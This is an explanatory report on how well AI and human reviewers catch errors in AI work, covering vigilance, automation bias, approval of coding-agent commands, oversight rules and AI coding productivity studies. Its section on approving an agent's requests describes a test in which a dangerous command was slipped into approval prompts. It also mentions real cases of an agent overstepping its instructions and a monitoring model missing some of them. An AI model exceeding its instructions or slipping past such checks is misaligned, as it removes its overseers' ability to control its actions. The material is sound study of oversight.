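A model that can find errors still has to look for them. In October 2026, Lijo tested how an AI reviewer decides how much to check, using one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 540 sessions. The model reviewed drafts that gave three financial figures for each of three companies, and some drafts contained one planted error. It could look up the true figures one line at a time. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes lost and a missed error as ten hours lost.

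The main comparison used 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it looked up figures for every draft and no error got through. When Lijo told it that the drafter erred only 3% of the time, it looked up no figures for 29 drafts, and nine of the 40 (22.5%) reached the client with a wrong figure. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors.

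The reviewer's decision to skip the full check followed from its instructions. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, which is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain a ten-hour error, and the stated rate was 3%. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so all the harm came from drafts in which it looked up no such line.

Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of Lijo's 40 cases, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites a study of AI code review by Alexopoulos and colleagues that suggests a better remedy. In that study, removing misleading descriptions of the code restored the reviewer's ability to find faults. A firm could similarly leave the drafter's record out of the instructions, or require the reviewer to look up every figure.

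The experiment involved one model and one kind of document, and it provides little evidence about how people behave. It does show that an AI reviewer's false pass rate can depend heavily on what someone tells it about the work, so a firm that measures the rate under one set of instructions can't assume it will be the same under another.

### False confidence and useful reviews

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence. In their economic model, firms check work only when checking costs less than they are willing to spend. AI checkers are cheap, so more work counts as checked. But if the checker and the generator fail on the same cases, errors can accumulate while the share of work counted as checked remains high. Catalini and colleagues assume that the errors are strongly correlated but do not measure the correlation.

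In the yes-or-no example, an AI check reduces errors, but by less than a firm would expect if it assumed that the two systems' errors were independent. With no checker, 20% of accepted answers would be wrong. With a checker from another model family, the measured correlations imply that 12% would be wrong, while the firm would expect 6%. The check improves the work if the alternative was no check, but may make it worse if the firm uses it to replace a careful human review.

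*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of AI reviewing, in which the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review. These reviews were added to the human reviews without replacing any, and were produced in less than a day for under \$1 a paper. In a voluntary survey with about 2,000 responses, 54% rated the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Respondents rated them better than human reviews at identifying technical errors, but also more likely to contain errors and to dwell on minor issues.

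Of the conference's reviewers and organisers who responded, 47% said the AI review had found problems that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their evaluation of the paper. The respondents chose to take part, and their opinions don't measure how many errors the AI reviews caught.

Software companies use models in a similar way, to comment on pull requests before a colleague reads them. The author can often test a comment by running the code, so a false alarm takes little effort to dismiss. A fault the model misses does little extra harm if the colleague still reads the change as carefully as before.

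OpenAI also found that a model can catch some of its own mistakes if it looks at its finished work. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect the layout. It did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Together with other instructions, such as avoiding unnecessary length, the instruction to inspect layouts raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

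An AI review may not be worth even its low price when the generator is already reliable. In another part of Lijo's experiment, a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 20 briefs, and Sonnet checked every figure and found nothing to correct. Using both models took 3.2 times as long and cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and neither method left errors in the finished briefs.

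## The limits of human attention in checking

AI checkers share many of the generator's mistakes, so a person often does the last check before anyone uses the work. Lijo's model assumes that this person searches equally well throughout a shift, however rare the errors are. But since the Second World War, psychologists have described four problems with human checking: attention fades during a session, searchers miss things that seldom appear, people defer to a machine's answer, and people who stop doing a task lose the skill they need to judge it. A remedy for one problem may not help with the others.

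### Fading attention

During the Second World War, British aircrews watched radar screens for German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and highly motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, as *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts. Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock-like dial for two hours. Its pointer moved one step a second, and the volunteers had to report when it moved two steps instead, which happened about a dozen times each half-hour. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and declined more slowly after that.

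Many later experiments found the same vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of this research, shows results from three laboratories. Detections fell over the session from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two.

Psychologists still disagree about why people detect fewer targets over time. People may get worse at telling a target from a non-target, or they may want more evidence before they report one. False alarms often decline along with correct detections, which suggests that people become more reluctant to report. But people may also daydream and stop looking for a while, which would reduce both too.

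More demanding tasks don't always show the decline. In some experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. The clock test is therefore probably a poor guide to how a lawyer reads a memo. It looks much more like approving a coding agent's commands one after another.

### Rare errors

Even people who are not tired miss rare targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

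The usual explanation, which Cox (2026) summarises in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one and give up sooner on pictures where they haven't found anything. Some of this may be the rational under-checking that Lijo's model predicts.

The effect seems to get much stronger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

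A more reliable AI system makes fewer errors, so its reviewers are in the same position as these players. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 outputs and misses errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured.

| Reliability of the AI | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors caught | Errors missed | Checking time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 465 | 35 | 22 minutes |
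| 90% | 100 | 84 | 16 | 2 hours |
| 99% | 10 | 7 | 3 | 24 hours |

The finished work still improves as the system becomes more reliable, because errors become rare faster than they become hard to notice. A system with 99% reliability and no reviewer lets through 10 errors per thousand outputs, which is fewer than a system with 90% reliability and a reviewer. But the reviewer contributes less as reliability rises, and the reading needed to catch one error grows from 22 minutes to 24 hours.

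The reviewer can also miss more errors in total if the firm uses the better system more often. The reviewer would miss 30 errors in 10,000 outputs at 99% reliability, compared with 16 in 1,000 outputs at 90%.

These miss rates come from people searching pictures for a few seconds, and the rates for reading code or prose may differ. People probably miss less in methodical checks, such as comparing every number with its source, because they notice if they stop halfway, while someone looking over a picture has no clear sign that the search is incomplete.

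### Deferring to the machine

When an AI system proposes an answer, people tend to accept it with less scrutiny than it deserves, which is known as *automation bias*. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. They also found that automation bias affects both experts and beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

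In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how far radiologists would follow wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

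| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The rarity of wrong suggestions can't explain this, since 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. The two columns cover different mammograms, so part of the gap could come from harder cases.

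A pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues, published in July 2026, avoids that problem because the same ten readers saw the same cases twice, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. On cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

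The tool's false alarms did no such damage. On healthy scans that it wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. Readers seem to judge marked areas for themselves but treat unmarked scans as safe. Eye-tracking showed that they looked slightly less at the cancers the tool had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That difference looks too small to explain the whole drop, so some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

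AI review of code and documents is safest when the next reader stays as careful as before, and the mammography results suggest that the reader may become less careful. But both experiments included far more AI mistakes than a radiologist would normally see, to measure how radiologists respond to them. The results therefore don't show that AI makes screening worse overall.

### Losing the skill to check

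Reviewers also need to know what good work looks like, and they learn much of this by doing the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes this argument about operators in automated factories and aircraft. Operators take over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. But manual skill deteriorates without use, and so does the ability to recall how the process behaves. After years of watching a machine, a once-skilled operator may therefore no longer have the skill to take over when it fails.

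Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would never have run a plant by hand, and so would lack the experience their predecessors could draw on when supervising its automation. By this argument, the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

*Ironies of Automation* presents an argument without experimental evidence. The best-known recent evidence comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI tool that highlights possible polyps. They looked only at examinations done without the tool. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

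That is a large drop in so short a time, but the study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of it. Given the statistical uncertainty, the drop could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. The study also measured how well doctors find growths by themselves, which is related to noticing what an AI has missed but isn't the same skill.

### Approving an agent's requests

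The largest body of data on routine human approval comes from coding agents. For a long time, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked users by default for permission before it ran commands or edited files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

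Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

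If people approve 97% of ordinary requests and 86% of dangerous ones, their approval is weak evidence that a command is safe, multiplying the odds by only about 1.1. Anthropic's automatic check, a language model that blocks risky commands, stopped 89.0% of the same dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

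Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product. The testers worked on an artificial project and had nothing of their own to lose, whereas developers might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own database. The fall from 17% to 5% may have occurred because the testers' attention faded, or because they inferred from 50 harmless requests that the next would be harmless too.

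The software developer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out that the automatic check missed 11% of the commands. The check also missed 17% of an earlier set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic concluded that switching to the automatic check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Many Claude Code users have stopped reviewing its actions. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. About 62% of users have either used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

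People approve fewer of an agent's actions individually as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of them, and that this share passes 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work as a whole.

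That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of careful monitoring. A user who approves nothing in advance has more reason to interrupt later. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also can't interrupt in time to stop a command that deletes something in a second.

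People pay more attention to some questions than others. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may often be changing their minds rather than spotting a mistake, but they are clearly reading the plans. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and they concern something the user knows and cares about. The new default also asks users fewer questions. The automatic check handles routine commands, and the agent goes back to asking the user after the check blocks three in a row or twenty in a session.

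### Rules that require human oversight

Some laws rely on human checking as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias. Being aware of the bias is unlikely to help much if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent it.

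In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and that official gets the blame when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies should have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works.

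In the Claude Code experiment, 86% of the testers approved the dangerous command, yet all 1,053 sessions would have counted as supervised under a rule that a person must approve every command.

Human oversight can still be worth requiring even if reviewers catch few individual errors, because a person responsible for a decision can hear an appeal or stop using a system that keeps failing. Green's argument applies to oversight as a way of catching errors, and a rule could address much of it by requiring organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

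### Countermeasures

The best-supported remedies are cheap ways to give reviewers rest or test them. Most of the evidence comes from simple laboratory tasks, so the effects on people who check AI work could be smaller.

| Countermeasure | Measured effect | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Short breaks | Much less decline during a session | About a tenth of the session |
| Planted errors with feedback | Fewer missed rare targets, more false alarms | Depends on how the errors are planted |
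| Second reader | Fewer misses in some experiments, no gain in another | Up to twice the checking time |
| Own judgement before seeing the AI's | Less reliance on wrong advice | Up to the full time of doing the task |
| Audit of a sample | Measures the error rate but leaves most work unchecked | Depends on the sample |

Asking people to concentrate doesn't help. When Mackworth urged volunteers to be especially attentive, the decline stayed the same, but a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed it. *The vigilance decrement* also describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Although even rested reviewers miss rare errors, a firm can get a similar benefit by rotating them between checking and other work, which costs little if the other work needs doing anyway.

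Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets, which *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists. Making people answer more slowly did not help, so requiring reviewers to spend a minimum time on each output may not help either. The only remedy that worked was adding bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether their answers were right, but this also led to more false alarms.

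Airports use software to insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tell the screeners whether they spotted the fakes. A firm could plant errors in AI drafts in the same way.

Planting errors does not always save time. Suppose a team adds 100 drafts with planted errors to the 1,000 outputs from a system with 99% reliability, so that one draft in ten is wrong. If the reviewer's catch rate rises from 70% to 84%, as in Wolfe and colleagues' first experiment, the reviewer catches on average 1.4 more of the ten real errors. Reading the additional drafts takes 1,000 minutes, or about 12 hours for each extra error caught. In Lijo's example an escaped error loses ten hours, so planting errors this way would take slightly more time than it saves.

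Planting errors in real drafts, as airports do with real bags, avoids most of the additional reading, but someone then has to remove every planted error. The planted errors also need to closely resemble real ones, or reviewers may learn to look for the wrong thing.

Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted should limit that problem. Planted errors also let a firm measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, which may be their more important use. Without them, a firm that finds few errors can't tell whether its AI is reliable or its reviewers are inattentive.

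Evidence conflicts on whether a second reader helps. Having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed for Wolfe and colleagues. But *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed fewer targets than single readers, and another experiment in which people did better when each looked for different kinds of target. Splitting the work might suit AI drafts, with one reviewer checking the citations and another the reasoning. But an AI answer may mislead both reviewers if they both see it. In the same paper's own experiments, rewarding people for finding rare targets reduced the effect, which supports the case for paying employees to check.

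Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer addresses automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared this and other ways of making people think first with just showing them the AI's suggestion and an explanation. People who had to think first followed wrong suggestions less often, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

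A first reading without AI adds more time when the task is longer. The mammography readers needed about half a minute per case, so it adds little there. For a memo that takes four hours to write, an associate would have to do much of the research before opening the AI's version, which would use up most of the time the AI saved.

Audits check a small sample thoroughly, which avoids the problem of keeping every reviewer alert. They can't catch errors in the rest of the work, so they suit cases where a single error does little harm and the firm mainly needs to know whether the error rate has changed.

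None of these measures preserves the skill to check. To maintain that skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Office workers could similarly do some tasks without AI. On the GDPval figures, GPT-5.5 makes an expert about 2.3 times as fast with one try per task. If the expert did every tenth task by hand, the speedup would fall to about 2.0. Bainbridge did not test how much practice is enough, and the right amount probably varies a great deal between surgery and accounting.

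## What AI coding tools do to output and to code review

GPT-5.5's speedup of 2.3 times is calculated from benchmark results. Software development is probably the best place to find out whether such gains appear in real work. Programmers have automatic tests, already review one another's changes, and use tools that record every change. If easy checking makes unreliable AI useful anywhere, it should do so here.

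### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 open-source developers. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their projects, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 issues that they wanted to work on anyway and forecast how long each would take. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each issue. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

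The developers in the study took 19% longer to complete issues when they were allowed to use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time on an issue reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, and they were idle somewhat more often than without AI. But they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up.

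By these figures, a task that takes two hours by hand takes about 143 minutes with AI, including 13 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 6 minutes of waiting. Without those 19 minutes, the task would still take slightly longer than by hand, so review alone doesn't explain the slowdown. The 9% of time recorded as reviewing and cleaning up may understate the time spent on checking, however, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately.

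Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and all said they had to modify it. This acceptance rate isn't comparable with GDPval's, because a suggestion usually covers only part of an issue and an accepted one may still need major changes.

The developers could ignore the AI whenever they expected it to slow them down, so a developer who judged it correctly would have lost no time. Becker and colleagues think the developers used it too much because they were over-optimistic. Some may also have accepted slower work because it was easier, since 69% kept using Cursor after the study. But their optimism had some basis, as AI did not slow them down on the issues where they forecast the largest savings.

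The trial tested AI in difficult conditions. Developers lost more time on kinds of task they had done before, and they complained that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

### How the averaging changes the result

The 19% comes from averaging proportional changes, so a task that takes twice as long cancels out one that takes half as long. If AI lengthens a one-hour task to two hours and shortens a ten-hour task to five, it makes no difference by this measure, although the total time falls from 11 hours to seven.

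Lijo reanalysed the same 246 issues by comparing total hours, which is what an employer pays for, and found a slowdown of 24%. Times varied more with AI allowed, and a few very long issues raise a total more than they raise a proportional average. The 24% figure is adjusted for difficulty, because the issues with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Without that adjustment, the increase in total hours is 34%.

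The estimate is also imprecise because the study had only 16 developers. METR's range runs from 2% to 39% slower, while Lijo's, from a more cautious method for small samples, barely includes zero. Each issue was done only once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. The data are compatible with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues.

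### A second trial that developers didn't want to join

METR (2026) began another experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI allowed, and the new ones took 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

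METR thinks the real speedup is probably larger, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI tended to be missing from the study. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A pay cut from \$150 an hour to \$50 probably added to the refusals. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

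Task times were also hard to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. An agent may therefore reduce the attention a task needs without reducing the measured hours per task.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing people and tasks. It estimated a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% for METR's data overall, but its author deliberately chose values that favour a high speedup.

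People's estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the first trial. They may have been doing work that suited AI better than the work in the trial did. But the developers in that trial misjudged their speedup by almost 40 percentage points, so these estimates are weak evidence of how large the gains are. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had that trial in mind.

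### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code.

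It reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.1 times as many. The order itself had little immediate effect, but output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as that developer used AI more.

AI may not account for all of the doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, adjusting for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is a gain of about 1.5 times at the level of use in April 2026. Estimates of the average effect of adoption from other methods range from 14% to 42%, and the lowest could be due to chance.

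The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. By April 2026 the company was spending \$856 a month on Claude Code for each developer, or roughly \$19 per pull request. At the \$150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial, \$19 buys less than eight minutes of a developer's time. Here too, running the model costs little compared with careful human review.

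### Who reviewed the extra code

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more people writing code. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. About half received a human approval without comment, both before and after.

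For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The table applies these shares to both numbers to show how much the totals changed.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 155 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

(The last column adds up to slightly more than 310 because the shares are rounded.)

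The number of reviews with comments grew by about two thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the median reviewer's approvals without comments roughly doubled. Most of the additional code was therefore accepted without a reviewer's comment or without any human review.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. But people who approve one request after another tend to pay less attention, and the records don't show which happened.

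AI tools took over much of the code review. The share of pull requests with an automatic AI review rose from 19% to 84% and overtook the share with a human review soon after the order. Late in the study, the company also began to accept some changes based on AI review and automatic approval.

When people did review AI-written changes, the changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. They received slightly more comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. Waiting for busy reviewers could explain the delay, though AI-written changes may also be more complex in ways that their size doesn't capture.

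This company avoided the kind of limit that human review puts on the GDPval speedup, partly because it stopped having a person review every change. Reviewers elsewhere probably face growing queues too. According to GitHub's *Octoverse*, developers merged a record 518.7 million pull requests on GitHub in 2025, 29% more than a year earlier.

### What flat reverts can show about quality

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, usually because those changes caused trouble, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have become more common if lighter review had let through many changes that broke the product. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely to follow them with a bug fix in the same project within two weeks than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

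It is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same, because developers revert a change only if they notice a fault and decide to undo the whole change. If 2% of changes have a serious fault and developers notice and revert half of those, the revert rate is 1%. If the share with faults doubles to 4%, but developers notice and revert only a quarter of those because they read less of the code, the revert rate is still 1%. The share of changes with an unnoticed fault, however, has tripled from 1% to 3%.

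Developers also repair many faults with a new change instead of a revert. At the company, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether the additional fixes addressed old bugs or new ones from AI-written code. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never be reverted, but poor quality was one reason METR's maintainers gave for rejecting AI patches that had passed the tests.

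Developers merged more code, so reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold even though a smaller share of merged changes was reverted. The company therefore had more failed changes to deal with. A thorough audit of random samples of code merged before and after the order would be a much better measure of quality than the revert rate.

### From written code to published software

Merged changes are useful only if they end up in software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at several stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

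The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone and submit a finished pull request. In the table, a commit is a set of changes a developer saves together, and a release is a version packaged for users. The first three columns of numbers show how much each generation adds to output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and the last shows output with all three relative to output without AI.

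| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3× |

Commits thus rise by 180%, but releases rise by only 30%. Some of the rise in commits may reflect people adopting new tools when they are about to get busy. But when Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular tool without AI, commits rose by only 23%.

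They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing or deciding what belongs together. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

(0.75*A*^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The numbers come from fitting the model to the autocomplete results. The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Even if *A* were infinite, the next stage would produce only 1.59 times as much. Releases are five stages after lines of code in the full model, so unlimited code would raise them by only 9%. Interactive agents raise releases by more, 20%, probably because they also help with later stages. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers expect AI to ease the human bottlenecks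 as it improves.

### How much of the gap is due to review

The formula fits the pattern, but it doesn't show which human work is scarce. Review by colleagues can explain only what happens after a developer opens a pull request, and with autocomplete the gain had already shrunk from 228% to 11% by then. Part of that drop may come from the time developers spend checking their own code, but it may also come from suggestions that make code longer without making it do more.

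With all three generations of tools, the gap between pull requests and releases is larger, at 2.5 times for pull requests and 1.3 times for releases. Review probably contributes, since the company that He and colleagues studied had twice the load per reviewer. But that company still merged about twice as many changes per developer, so review can slow output without stopping most of the growth. Testing, product decisions and release schedules may matter as much. A team that publishes once a month can also put twice as many features into each release without raising the number of releases. Thirty weeks is also a short time for a large project to ship.

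Review also can't explain why people don't use the additional software once it is released. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before spring 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, and new apps on Google's Play Store recovered modestly after years of decline. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores, as measured by downloads or, for Apple, by ratings. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%.

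Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people have no time to discover and try them. Their data also leave out software that companies build for internal use, where AI could be useful without producing any downloads.

Some growth in software output would have happened without AI. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that software packages created after ChatGPT's launch had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with six for packages from 2014. But the number had already reached ten in 2019, well before modern AI coding tools.

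### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Design | AI tools | What counts as output | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Random choice for each of 246 tasks | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Tasks fixed in advance, timed until after review | 19% more time |
| METR, second trial | Random choice for each of 800+ tasks | Tools from late 2025 onwards | Tasks fixed in advance | 18% less time for returning developers, 4% less for new ones |
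| He and colleagues | Each developer before and after adoption, at one company | Cursor and Claude Code, in a period up to Claude Opus 4.6 | Pull requests per month | About 1.5× as many |
| Demirer and colleagues | Adopters against similar developers a year earlier | Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, 2022 to early 2026 | Commits, pull requests, releases | 2.8× the commits, 1.3× the releases |

The results differ partly because they are in different units. Finishing a task in 18% less time means finishing about 1.2 times as many tasks an hour, so the gap with the 1.5 times at the company is smaller than it looks. Counts of pull requests can also rise because AI makes small extra jobs worth doing. METR's trials mostly exclude those jobs, because the developers chose their tasks before they knew whether they could use AI.

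The age of the code also matters. At the company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. METR's first trial used projects averaging about ten years old, where one would expect small gains at best.

The remaining difference is probably due to when the studies were run, because the trials with the lowest estimates used the oldest tools. He and colleagues emphasise practice, because developers at the company doubled their output only after using AI for about nine months. But the models improved during the same months, and the company's data can't separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains of early Claude Code users rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, while the gains of early autocomplete users, whose model didn't change, did not grow with practice. This suggests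 that better models are the main explanation, and that the gains from current tools are larger than any of these studies measured.

The company's gain of about 1.5 times is still below the 2.3 times that the GDPval formula gives for GPT-5.5. The formula covers single, well-specified tasks, while a developer's month also includes meetings, design and reviewing other people's code. None of the four studies audited the finished software for errors, so their data can't give a break-even price for an error. The nearest measure is from METR's first trial, in which developers spent 15 minutes per issue on fixes after review when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it wasn't. That difference could be due to chance.

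## Tasks where checking costs as much as doing the work

Software developers at the company that doubled its output didn't review everything that AI helped them write, and most other work is harder to check than software. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify. Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size has all five, and Google's AlphaEvolve solves problems like this by generating many candidates and keeping the best. A legal research memo has hardly any of these properties.

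| Property | Packing hexagons | Legal research memo |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Smaller is better | Lawyers can disagree about whether a case supports a point |
| A check takes seconds | A computer measures the hexagon | Someone has to read the cases |
| Many answers can go through the check at once | More computers check more candidates | Every further memo needs more of a lawyer's time |
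| The result closely tracks real quality | The measurement is exact | Even a careful reader misses errors |
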